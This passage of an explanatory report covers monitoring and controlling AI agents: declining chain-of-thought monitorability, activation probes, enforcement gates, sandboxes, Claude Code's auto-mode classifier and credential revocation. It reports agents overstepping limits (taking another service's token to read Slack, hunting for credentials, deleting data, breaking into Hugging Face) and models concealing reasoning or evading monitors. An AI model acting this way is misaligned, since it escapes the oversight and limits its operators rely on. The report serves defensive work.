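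Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company needs auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Most of the decline comes from Astra writing shorter traces, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. At longer trace lengths, the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly closes, but not everywhere. In one set of health questions, adding the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion, which left a monitor little evidence of the influence.

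Astra can also do more reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing it down. AISI estimates, in figures published by OpenAI, that with no written reasoning GPT-5.6 Sol can solve a competition maths problem that would take a person 3.6 minutes half the time. For Astra, the figure is 30.9 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if its training data included some of the problems. If it is roughly right, Astra's written reasoning may show no trace of a mistake or plan that would take a person half an hour to work out.

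Fortune (2026) reported that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers several times and so can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, according to Davies and Bearman. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Google DeepMind has called its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, though it says the model's reasoning traces remain legible and informative.

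### Training can teach a model to conceal

If training penalises a model for writing "Let's hack", the model can learn to stop hacking or to keep hacking without writing it down, which may be easier. Davies and Bearman cite Baker and colleagues for this risk, and OpenAI says it avoids putting strong training pressure directly on reasoning traces.

OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores. It concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on how well monitors could read those models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment, reports that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern its reviewer would otherwise have had about the risk from the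 affected models. These findings are reassuring, but the incident shows that a laboratory with a policy against grading traces could break it unintentionally. A company that buys access to a model has no way to check for this.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning traces. So monitorability can fall substantially even when a lab avoids the best-known way of damaging it.

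### A model can shape its trace on purpose

OpenAI calls a model's ability to do this "controllability". Its test suite, CoT-Control, pairs more than 13,000 problems with instructions about the reasoning trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain keywords. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 models in March 2026, and later system cards added results for newer models.

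| Model | Length of trace | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models, March 2026 | Mixed | 0.1% to 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

Longer traces are harder to control, so only rows with the same trace length can be compared. Model size matters less than trace length. In two families of open models, the larger ones controlled their traces somewhat better, but the gain tapered off as models grew. Additional training used to weaken this control. The controllability score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Astra's controllability instead rose during training. OpenAI is still investigating why, but it is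 "quite confident" that a change in architecture is not the cause. It has also found that controllability rises together with the ability to work without written reasoning.

In AISI's own test, Astra followed the instruction in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jump doesn't seem to be industry-wide. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1 with the best-performing prompt. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for length.

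A model that can write its reasoning in lowercase on request may still be unable to hide wrongdoing in it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on both the instruction and the monitoring test. High controllability is therefore a warning sign, but a poor basis for predicting how much a particular monitor will miss. There is also direct evidence that monitors can fail. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and Shiromani and Richter found that a misleading reasoning trace can defeat monitors on hacks that can be detected only from the reasoning.

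OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside innocent-looking text, so it expects the risk to be mostly confined to tasks that need no written reasoning. But AISI found Astra doing far more of those tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also argues that a model's need to reason in writing does not guarantee that monitoring will work.

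### What a customer can read

OpenAI's monitors can read the raw trace, but its customers cannot. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's developer documentation for models such as GPT-5.5, the API does not show reasoning tokens, although customers pay for them. OpenAI provides a summary of the reasoning only on request, and for some recent models the customer's organisation may have to be verified first. Companies that don't want OpenAI to store their data can receive the reasoning in encrypted form. They cannot read it, but they can send it back with the next request so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

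The exception is OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, which companies can run on their own machines. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the model's raw reasoning and notes that the hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

With Anthropic's models, the reasoning can pass through a customer's gateway. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*, the documentation of one such gateway, explains that a response can contain "thinking blocks", which the customer must return with the results of any tool calls. A platform at the gateway can therefore find the blocks, but their presence doesn't show whether they contain the full reasoning or a summary. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has said that it may give outside evaluators access to raw traces when an assurance exercise warrants it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates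 AI models, has had such access from several developers under agreed terms. These arrangements for auditors don't help a company that wants to watch its own agents every day. For each model it uses, the company has to find out whether its platform will receive the full text, a summary, an encrypted block or nothing.

Laboratories have reason to withhold raw reasoning traces, since competitors could use them to train their own models and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A third-party platform may therefore have much less information than the laboratory's own monitors. A recall figure that a laboratory measured with raw traces does not apply to a product that receives only summaries.

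The monitor may not receive even the summaries. AISI planned to rely on them in its own cyber evaluations of Astra, but found that up to 80% were missing on long simulated runs. If 80% were missing and an agent mentioned its plan only once, the monitor would have a one-in-five chance of receiving the summary of that passage, and the summary might omit the plan.

Customers of Astra get some protection from OpenAI, which says that it monitors all of the released model's tool use and that its production monitor has access to the full context, including the model's reasoning. But OpenAI is looking for misaligned behaviour in general, and may not know that a particular company forbids its agents to touch the payroll system on a Friday.

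A platform without access to the trace still has the text that the agent writes for its user between tool calls. Shiromani and Richter use "reasoning" to mean the messages the agent writes at each step, which can differ from the model's hidden thinking, so the figures from Terminal Wrench show the value of text that a customer may well be able to see. A company can also instruct its agents to explain each call before making it. The weakness of these explanations is that the agent writes them for an audience and may shorten them. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examined small models that can run their layers more or fewer times. In several examples, running the layers more times produced shorter final answers that no longer mentioned the cue that led to them, although the reasoning still did.

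### Activation classifiers and action logs as substitutes

Activation classifiers read the numbers inside the model, so in principle they still work when the trace is empty. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that reasons in internal states instead of words. The model had a planted fault, and a probe on those states detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine. The result is encouraging, but training a probe is much easier for a planted fault than for one nobody has seen.

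A probe's score can also be hard to interpret, so staff who shut down an agent because of one would have a score to justify the decision but no explanation. Shiromani and Richter trained a probe on the activations of a model acting as a monitor. On hacks that had misled the monitor, the probe did better than the monitor's written verdict, with an AUC of up to 0.98. A control experiment showed that this gap did not establish that the monitor had recognised the hacks without saying so.

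Probes also share a weakness with traces, because a model trained against a probe can learn internal patterns that the probe misses. OpenAI names activation monitoring as one alternative to reading traces, but customers of hosted models can access neither the activations nor the raw traces, so it doesn't help most companies that buy platforms.

Anyone who controls a gateway or a server has access to action logs, which record what the agent did regardless of what it wrote about its actions. The system card describes a simulated run in which a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The log would show the token and the messages, and a rule against using another service's credentials would cover the case whatever Astra's motive.

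Logs are least useful when an agent has left work undone or done it badly. They can show that an agent ran 40 tests and skipped 3, but not whether it skipped them to hide a failure. A company can often check the result directly by having someone else run the three tests. This takes longer than reading a sentence in the agent's reasoning trace, but it works even when the trace is wrong.

### How much weight to put on traces

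The case for reading traces is strong while they remain informative. Supervisors can spot a plan before the agent carries it out, and can detect some misbehaviour that is not visible in its actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. OpenAI was judging its own system after the event, but its claim is at least plausible, given how openly earlier models wrote about such misbehaviour.

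One argument against relying on reasoning traces is that monitoring them may become less effective. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that trace monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job in a year. That may be too pessimistic. OpenAI is trying to reverse the rise in controllability and says it will not accept further losses in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. But it hasn't said where the limit is, and it admits to "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts will succeed. A company that installs a platform this year will probably be running very different models on it next year.

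These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because an incriminating trace is much better evidence than an innocent one. If an agent writes "I'll disable the log first", the operator has good reason to stop it, but a trace with nothing suspicious in it may come from a harmless agent or may simply be short. So a platform can use the reasoning to raise its suspicion of an action, but never to lower it. In practice this means running two monitors, one that sees only the actions and one that sees everything, and responding if either raises an alarm.

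If a run is flagged whenever either monitor flags it, the combined recall is at least as high as that of the action-only monitor, however bad the traces become. There are more false alarms, but their rate is at most the sum of the two monitors' rates. If each monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs, together they flag no more than 0.2%. The combination still misses cases that only an honest trace would have revealed. For those, the company needs limits that apply before anyone suspects anything, such as an access token that cannot delete data.

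A buyer can measure how much a product depends on reasoning traces by running it on the same recorded incidents with and without them. Davies and Bearman want AI developers to publish this comparison regularly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report some version of it, but their tasks and methods differ so much that their results can't be compared directly. For a platform, the run with reasoning should include only the text that the customer's provider supplies, with the same share of summaries missing as in real use.

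## How can an action be stopped before it takes effect?

An access token without delete permission prevents an agent from deleting data, even if every monitor misses the warning signs. But a useful agent usually needs some dangerous permissions. An agent that maintains servers has to be able to restart them, and it may restart the wrong one. To prevent that, software has to check each request before it takes effect and be able to refuse it.

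### Five places to refuse a request

A request passes through several pieces of software between the model and the system it changes. The last is the receiving server, which often belongs to someone else, as in the PocketOS case, where it belonged to Railway. A company can usually put its own checks at five earlier points.

| Enforcement point | What it receives | What it can refuse | What passes it by |
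|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, between harness and model | Prompts and replies, including requested tool calls | A prompt, or a reply with a forbidden call in it | Whatever a program does once it is running |
| Harness | The tool call, the user's request and the history of the session | Any tool call | What a permitted command goes on to do |
| Tool gateway, between harness and tool servers | The name of the tool and its arguments | Calls to the tools behind it | Shell commands, and services the agent contacts directly |
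| Operating system (kernel or sandbox) | Files opened, programs started, connections made | Access to a file, program or address | The reason for the action, and its effects on a remote server |
| Network | Destinations and amounts of data, and contents if it can decrypt them | A connection or a transfer | Everything on the agent's own machine |

The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program has to send it a request, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a server.

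A check near the model has access to more information about the task, but a check near the effect is harder to bypass. At PocketOS, a check in the harness would have had access to both the user's request and the `volumeDelete` command. A check in the kernel would have detected a program connecting to Railway, but probably not the command, because such traffic is normally encrypted.

The harness is the natural place to start because every tool call begins there. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness in which the model proposes actions and the host application decides whether to carry them out, but it doesn't claim any formal guarantee of safety. One weakness is that other code may run inside the harness. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), plugins for Anthropic's coding agent can run code inside Claude Code itself, where it could in principle interfere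 with the checks.

### One logged action, about seven processes

The harness also has limited information about what a command will do. A log might record that the agent ran `python build.py`, but that script could start other programs, read other files and contact a server. The security vendor Sysdig reports that for every action an agent writes in its log, the kernel registers about seven processes. The figure comes from early use of Sysdig's product AI Defense, and Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* does not explain how Sysdig counted. Most of those processes are probably harmless helpers, but anyone who reviews only the agent's log won't see them.

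AI Defense collects data from both the harness and the kernel. It checks each action against the customer's policy and allows it, blocks it or holds it for approval. If a forbidden action gets past this check, the product kills the process, which may be too late to prevent the action's effects. Help Net Security reports that policies begin in alert mode, so a new customer has only passive monitoring until it turns on enforcement.

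Checking the text of a command can fail even when the text is complete. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent runs three commands. The agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, then uploads the file again. The third command has the same text as the first, but it is unsafe because the file now contains the inventory.

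A system called Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and traces its system calls, while a local proxy holds any outgoing network requests. If the policy allows everything the command tried to do, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both. Tether also labels each file, and the label follows the data through any number of copies. If the agent copies a sensitive inventory into a report, the report is labeled sensitive too, and Tether blocks its upload.

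System calls don't show whether the data a program wrote came from the data it read. Tether treats the written data as if it did, which causes some false alarms but avoids missing a real transfer. In tests on two collections of coding-agent runs, it caught every attack within its scope and wrongly flagged 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs.

The perfect score covers only attacks within Tether's scope. It leaves out attacks that violate no rule about the flow of data, such as a deliberate flaw in code that the agent was supposed to write. It also leaves out actions whose effects Tether cannot trace, such as database queries. Tether can block these altogether but cannot tell a good query from a bad one. At PocketOS, Tether could have held the request to Railway. It would have refused the request if someone had labelled the file with the token as sensitive and written a rule against contacting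 outside servers after reading such a file.

### Every route has to pass the check

A control can reliably stop an action only if every way of taking that action goes through it. Security engineers call this complete mediation. Suppose a company requires approval for the "delete volume" tool at its tool gateway. An agent with a shell and a token can send the same instruction directly to the cloud provider, as the agent at PocketOS did, and delete the data even though the gateway is working as intended.

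Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives four conditions that together guarantee prevention:

1. Every effect passes through a point that can hold it.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so each check uses an up-to-date history.
3. The check rejects every unsafe request, and the request waits for the verdict.
4. A rejection stops the request, and so does a failure of the check.

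The second condition is easy to overlook. If an agent may refund up to $1,000 a day and sends two requests for $800 at once, the system can approve both before it has recorded either. The fourth condition describes a fail-closed control, which blocks requests when the monitor fails. Many operators would rather let requests through when a monitor times out, so that a fault in the monitor doesn't stop all work, but then actions can take effect without being checked.

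A log cannot prove that these conditions hold. Ferrando points out that software can record a tool call before it runs and still be unable to stop it. A buyer who finds "before execution" in a product's log should test whether a refusal prevents the call.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents with written rules and with a gate that enforced them. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of these, an agent tried to purge a calendar and the gate refused it seven times. The agent reported that the gate had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A gate that checked only whether a credential was valid might have accepted that token. Such attempts were uncommon. With a neutral rules file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The study's analysis returned "no verdict" on every comparison, so it does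 not establish how much safer the gate made the agents.

### OpenShell and Windows execution containers

Nvidia's OpenShell, the software part of its Open Agent Safety Platform, runs the agent in a sandbox and enforces rules on it from a separate process. Nvidia argues that guardrails inside the agent's own process leave the agent policing itself. Existing agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, can run inside OpenShell without changes.

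HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that OpenShell lets an agent reach the network only through a component called the supervisor. OpenShell can also let an agent use a service without giving it the credential, so the agent has no token to use elsewhere.

By default, OpenShell denies any request the rules do not allow. According to Nvidia, it checks which program is making the request, where the request is going, and its method (the type of request) and path (the address on the server). The rules can therefore let an agent read from a site but not send anything to it. They work less well for services that receive every command at one address, with the command's name in the body of the message, because a deletion and a harmless query can then have the same method and path.

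OpenShell also includes a model gateway, which Nvidia calls a privacy router. It keeps sensitive text on local models and sends text to outside models only when the customer's policy permits. This protects confidential data but would not stop a local program that is already deleting files.

Nvidia's network tool, Sentry, runs on a separate processor that the agent's software cannot reach. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports Nvidia's claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its boundary. HotHardware notes that Nvidia has given few details of what this means. Even if the figure is right, it applies only to behaviour that Sentry recognises as a violation.

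Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) build similar limits into Windows. They became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. The developer writes a configuration file listing the files and network addresses the agent may use, and the operating system enforces the list. The agent cannot change its own permissions. For example, an agent that edits a website could work on the project's files but not open the user's personal documents.

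The containers differ in how far they separate the agent from the user. A process container restricts a program within the user's own session, which is fast enough for a coding agent. A session container gives the agent its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says this lets administrators distinguish the agent's activity from the user's. Microsoft also plans stronger containers based on virtual machines, because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. These were still experimental in October.

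Developers can run process containers in three modes, described in Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the rules don't allow. Learning mode blocks the same things and lists them in a report. Permissive mode records forbidden operations but lets them through, so developers can find out what an agent needs before restricting it. The container's rules provide no active control over an agent left in permissive mode.

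Both products depend on someone writing good rules. An agent with permission to edit the customer database can ruin it without leaving its sandbox. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* notes that Nvidia's platform doesn't stop a model from making mistakes or deceiving people, and that customers must write their own permissions. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, said in IT Brew's *Can new tools help organizations lock down “rogue” AI agents?* that he expects a lot of work for companies that adopt such tools. He suggests letting staff try agents in a sandbox and writing the policies once it is clear how they use them.

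### Which policies a blocking monitor can enforce

Some policies, however well written, cannot be enforced by any blocking monitor. According to Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a monitor that watches a run and stops it before a violation can enforce a policy only if every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and no later step can undo it.

A monitor can enforce the policy "no deletion without valid approval" by refusing any deletion request that lacks such approval. It cannot enforce "a report is eventually filed" in this way, because an agent that has not yet filed the report could still file it later, so there is never a point at which the policy has definitely failed.

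A midnight deadline lets the monitor detect that the report is missing, but blocking actions cannot get the report written. A company can often get round this by turning the duty into a prohibition the monitor can enforce, such as "no incident may be closed until its report has been filed". The agent may still never file the report, but then the incident stays open and somebody will probably ask why.

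Ferrando expresses the same idea formally. Let L be the set of acceptable histories, u the effects so far and x the effect that the agent now requests. The gate releases x only if

ux ∈ L

where ux means the history u followed by x. L must be prefix-closed, which means that every beginning of an acceptable history is also acceptable. The proof is short. The run starts with an empty history, which is acceptable. A refusal leaves the history unchanged, and the gate releases an effect only if the longer history is acceptable too. So as long as the four conditions hold, the agent can never produce an unacceptable history.

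This history contains only completed effects and omits refused attempts. Suppose an agent requests a deletion without approval, the gate refuses it, and a person then approves the deletion. A monitor that treats the first attempt as a permanent violation will still refuse when the agent asks again. That may be sensible for an agent under suspicion. A gate that checks only the present request against completed effects would allow the deletion, and a separate log would record the earlier attempt.

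### Blocking a repair without valid approval

Ferrando applies this to an agent that responds to computer incidents. A monitor guards six operations: making an initial assessment, validating an approval, collecting diagnostics, saving a checkpoint, carrying out a destructive repair and sending an external report. The agent may carry out the repair only if an approval is at most six steps old and a checkpoint at most three. Ferrando chose both limits for the demonstration. The agent may not send a report that contains secret information.

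The approval comes from a function in the application, and the monitor ignores any text from the model saying that someone has approved the repair. Approvals expire based on a count of steps, which includes every guarded attempt and every completed tool call. An approval can therefore expire while the agent is collecting diagnostics. Simplifying the monitor's input is risky because, if someone filtered out the diagnostic steps to save time, an old approval would look recent.

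In the first of four runs with a small language model, the agent had a valid approval and completed both the repair and the report. The monitor blocked the repair in the second run, where the approval was missing, and in the third, where it was stale. In the fourth, the monitor allowed the repair but blocked a report that contained a secret. Blocking the report did not undo the repair, which had already happened. These runs illustrate the mechanism, but one run per situation is too few to show how often an agent would attempt an unsafe repair or how well the monitor would do on real incidents.

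A separate test used 34 scripted requests instead of a language model. Six were unsafe, and all six went through when no monitor was active. The monitor for approvals and checkpoints let two of the unsafe requests through, as did a second monitor that checked only the text and destination of reports. The two monitors together stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe requests.

The next test shows how a gate can fail when it has only part of the history. Approvals happened inside the agent's own workflow, while reports went out through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A monitor that received only the MCP requests had no record of any approval, so it blocked both legitimate reports. A monitor that received everything except the incident's identifier made the opposite mistake, accepting an approval for one incident as permission to report on another. A company whose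 only check is at a tool gateway could run into either problem.

Fixed checks like these add little delay. Adding one monitor to a guarded tool call delayed the call by about 0.28 milliseconds, not counting the time the monitor took to evaluate it. When a language model does the evaluation, that time is likely to be most of the delay.

### A second model decides: Claude Code's auto mode

Coding agents get such varied requests that nobody could write a rule for every dangerous command. Claude Code's auto mode instead uses a second model, called the classifier, to identify dangerous commands. Auto mode was optional at first, but Anthropic made it the default on several plans from 14 August 2026, and by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Runs without a user interface still start in manual mode.

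Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how each tool call proceeds:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode ignores permissions broad enough to run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
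3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code turns to the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run.

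The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Auto mode therefore doesn't depend on the reasoning trace. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped.

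| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to steal data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

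One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the PocketOS case. An agent hit an authentication error and began to search configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode is meant to block this, but by Anthropic's description, the same search with Claude Code's built-in search tool would pass at the first step because searching changes nothing. The classifier could block the agent later, when it tried to use the token in a shell command.

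BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from a separate stress test. The test used 128 scenarios about tasks such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (115 of 142) and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors.

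The classifier received only 160 of the 253 actions. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached it, because an earlier step had already let them through. A better classifier would not fix this failure of complete mediation, the principle that every action must be checked. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did check.

Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since its first tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, fell from 12% to 7%. It also reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. The second result is little evidence of auto mode's effectiveness, because the average success rate against the newest models was only 0.09% with no permission checks.

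Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap between 7% and 81%. Sending a password file to a stranger is dangerous whatever the user said, but whether the agent may delete a particular branch depends on what the user meant. A vague request gives the classifier little evidence of that.

### Asking the user every time

One way to address this problem is to ask the user, who knows what they meant, before each risky action. Claude Code did this by default before auto mode. But people who answer the same kind of question all day tend to stop reading it, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are presumably harmless.

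A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases it allowed a command that the tester had refused.

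Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the testers had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own database was at risk, because the project wasn't theirs. The result therefore doesn't show that developers in general catch only one dangerous command in seven. Within the sessions, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That drop is harder to dismiss, because they had no more at stake at the start than at the end. Some of it might still come from differences between the testers, if those who got through many prompts were the ones who read them least.

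Data from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to auto mode alone.

Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Users who find an approval step annoying may turn it off and lose its protection.

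People are more critical when asked to approve something larger. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must have been turned down over design rather than danger, but the rejections show that users do read plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A developer whose agent asks only before deleting production data, perhaps twice a month, is much more likely to read the question than one who has clicked "approve" 50 times that day.

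## How are an agent's permissions revoked while it is working?

An operator who no longer trusts an agent can revoke a permission instead of judging the agent's requests one at a time. Every later request that needs the permission then fails, but the agent keeps running and can continue the rest of its work. How quickly the revocation takes effect, and who else loses access, depends on where the agent got its authority.

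### Four sources of authority

Microsoft (2026) describes Entra Agent ID, which gives each agent its own identity in a company's directory, with its own permissions and audit trail, instead of a shared, generic application identity. If an agent misbehaves, an administrator can disable its identity without affecting anything else.

An agent can also act for a user through delegated access. The user or an administrator consents to a specific permission, such as `Mail.Read`, which Microsoft describes as limited to that user's data. Withdrawing consent ends the agent's access to the mailbox but not the user's. But if the agent uses the user's own login, cutting off the agent locks out the user too. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account it works in, and that doing so should also stop any pending automated work.

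Revocation is much more disruptive when several programs sign in through a shared service account. If twelve agents and a nightly payroll job share one, disabling it stops all thirteen, and the logs may not show which of them caused the trouble. An administrator might well hesitate to stop payroll, and the agent at fault keeps its access in the meantime.

A stored key, like the token in the file at PocketOS, works for anyone who has a copy. Before revoking it, the operator has to know that the agent has it and then find out what else depends on it.

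| Source of authority | What the operator revokes | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own identity | The agent's identity in the directory | Nobody, unless other agents work under its authority |
| Delegated access | The user's consent for this agent | Nobody; the user keeps their own access |
| Shared service account | The account or its password | Every program that signs in with it |
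| Stored key | The key | Everyone with a copy |

Agents with their own identities can still share a template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. Microsoft says that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents". That is useful if the fault is in the template, but excessive if only one agent in fifty has gone wrong.

An agent with its own identity can still be given overly broad permissions. Microsoft (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job looks read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, grants it more write access than it needs, and never revisits the decision.

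### Five steps, and the one that Okta's switch covers

Disabling an identity doesn't necessarily end its access. An agent usually gets an access token from an authorization server, the issuer, and presents that token to the systems it uses. Full revocation therefore takes five steps:

1. Stop the issuer from granting the agent new tokens.
2. Invalidate the tokens the agent already has.
3. Tell the systems that accept those tokens.
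4. End any open sessions, because a system may have checked the token once at sign-in and not since.
5. Reach any sub-agents that hold copies of the tokens or weaker tokens made from them.

Okta, which sells identity management software, offers a kill switch that stops an AI agent from obtaining new tokens. According to Okta, an administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorization server. The agent's existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately. If other applications get their tokens from the same authorization server, disabling it would presumably stop them from getting new ones too.

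As of June 2026, nothing triggered the switch automatically. Okta said automatic triggers were planned, and advised customers who needed a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. The delay therefore includes the time it takes someone to read an alert, find the instructions, disable three components and revoke the tokens.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

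Suppose an agent's token lasts 60 minutes, and an administrator disables the agent and revokes the token 10 minutes after it was issued. What the agent can still do depends on how each receiving system checks tokens.

| How the system checks the token | Remaining access |
|---|---|
| Checks only the expiry date | Up to 50 minutes |
| Asks the issuer at every call | None; the next call fails |
| Asks the issuer and reuses the answer for 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds |

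Checking only the expiry date is common because it is fast. The system can verify the token's digital signature without contacting another system. Revoking the token doesn't change the signature, so the token still works until it expires. If trouble is equally likely at any point in a one-hour token's life, the agent keeps its access for 30 minutes on average after the trouble starts.

An agent that opens 40,000 customer records an hour could open about 33,000 more in 50 minutes, but only about 330 in 30 seconds. Checking the token with its issuer would not help if the administrator had disabled the agent but forgotten to revoke the token, because the issuer would still report the token as valid.

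Checking every call with the issuer adds to the issuer's load. A company with 1,000 agents that each make two calls a second would send it 2,000 checks a second. If each agent uses one token with one system, reusing answers for 30 seconds cuts this to about 33 a second. A system can also check every deletion or payment with the issuer but reuse recent answers for reads.

The company can also issue shorter-lived tokens. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes, after which the agent has to request a new token. A system that checks only the expiry date would accept a revoked token for at most five minutes, and the 1,000 agents would together need about three renewals a second. The paper also considers checking a token with a validation service when it is used, and describes the added delay as acceptable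 in most cases.

Short-lived tokens and checks at every call make agents more dependent on the token issuer. If the issuer goes down, a system that checks tokens with it at every call must either refuse all requests or accept tokens it can't verify. If the system fails closed, the outage would stop every agent. When agents renew their tokens only at expiry, all of those with five-minute tokens would lose access by the end of a five-minute outage, compared with about one in twelve of those with 60-minute tokens.

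The issuer can instead notify the receiving systems as soon as it revokes a token, so they don't have to keep checking whether the token is still valid. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends the Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation for passing on security events in near real time. This helps only with systems that support the standard and act on the message.

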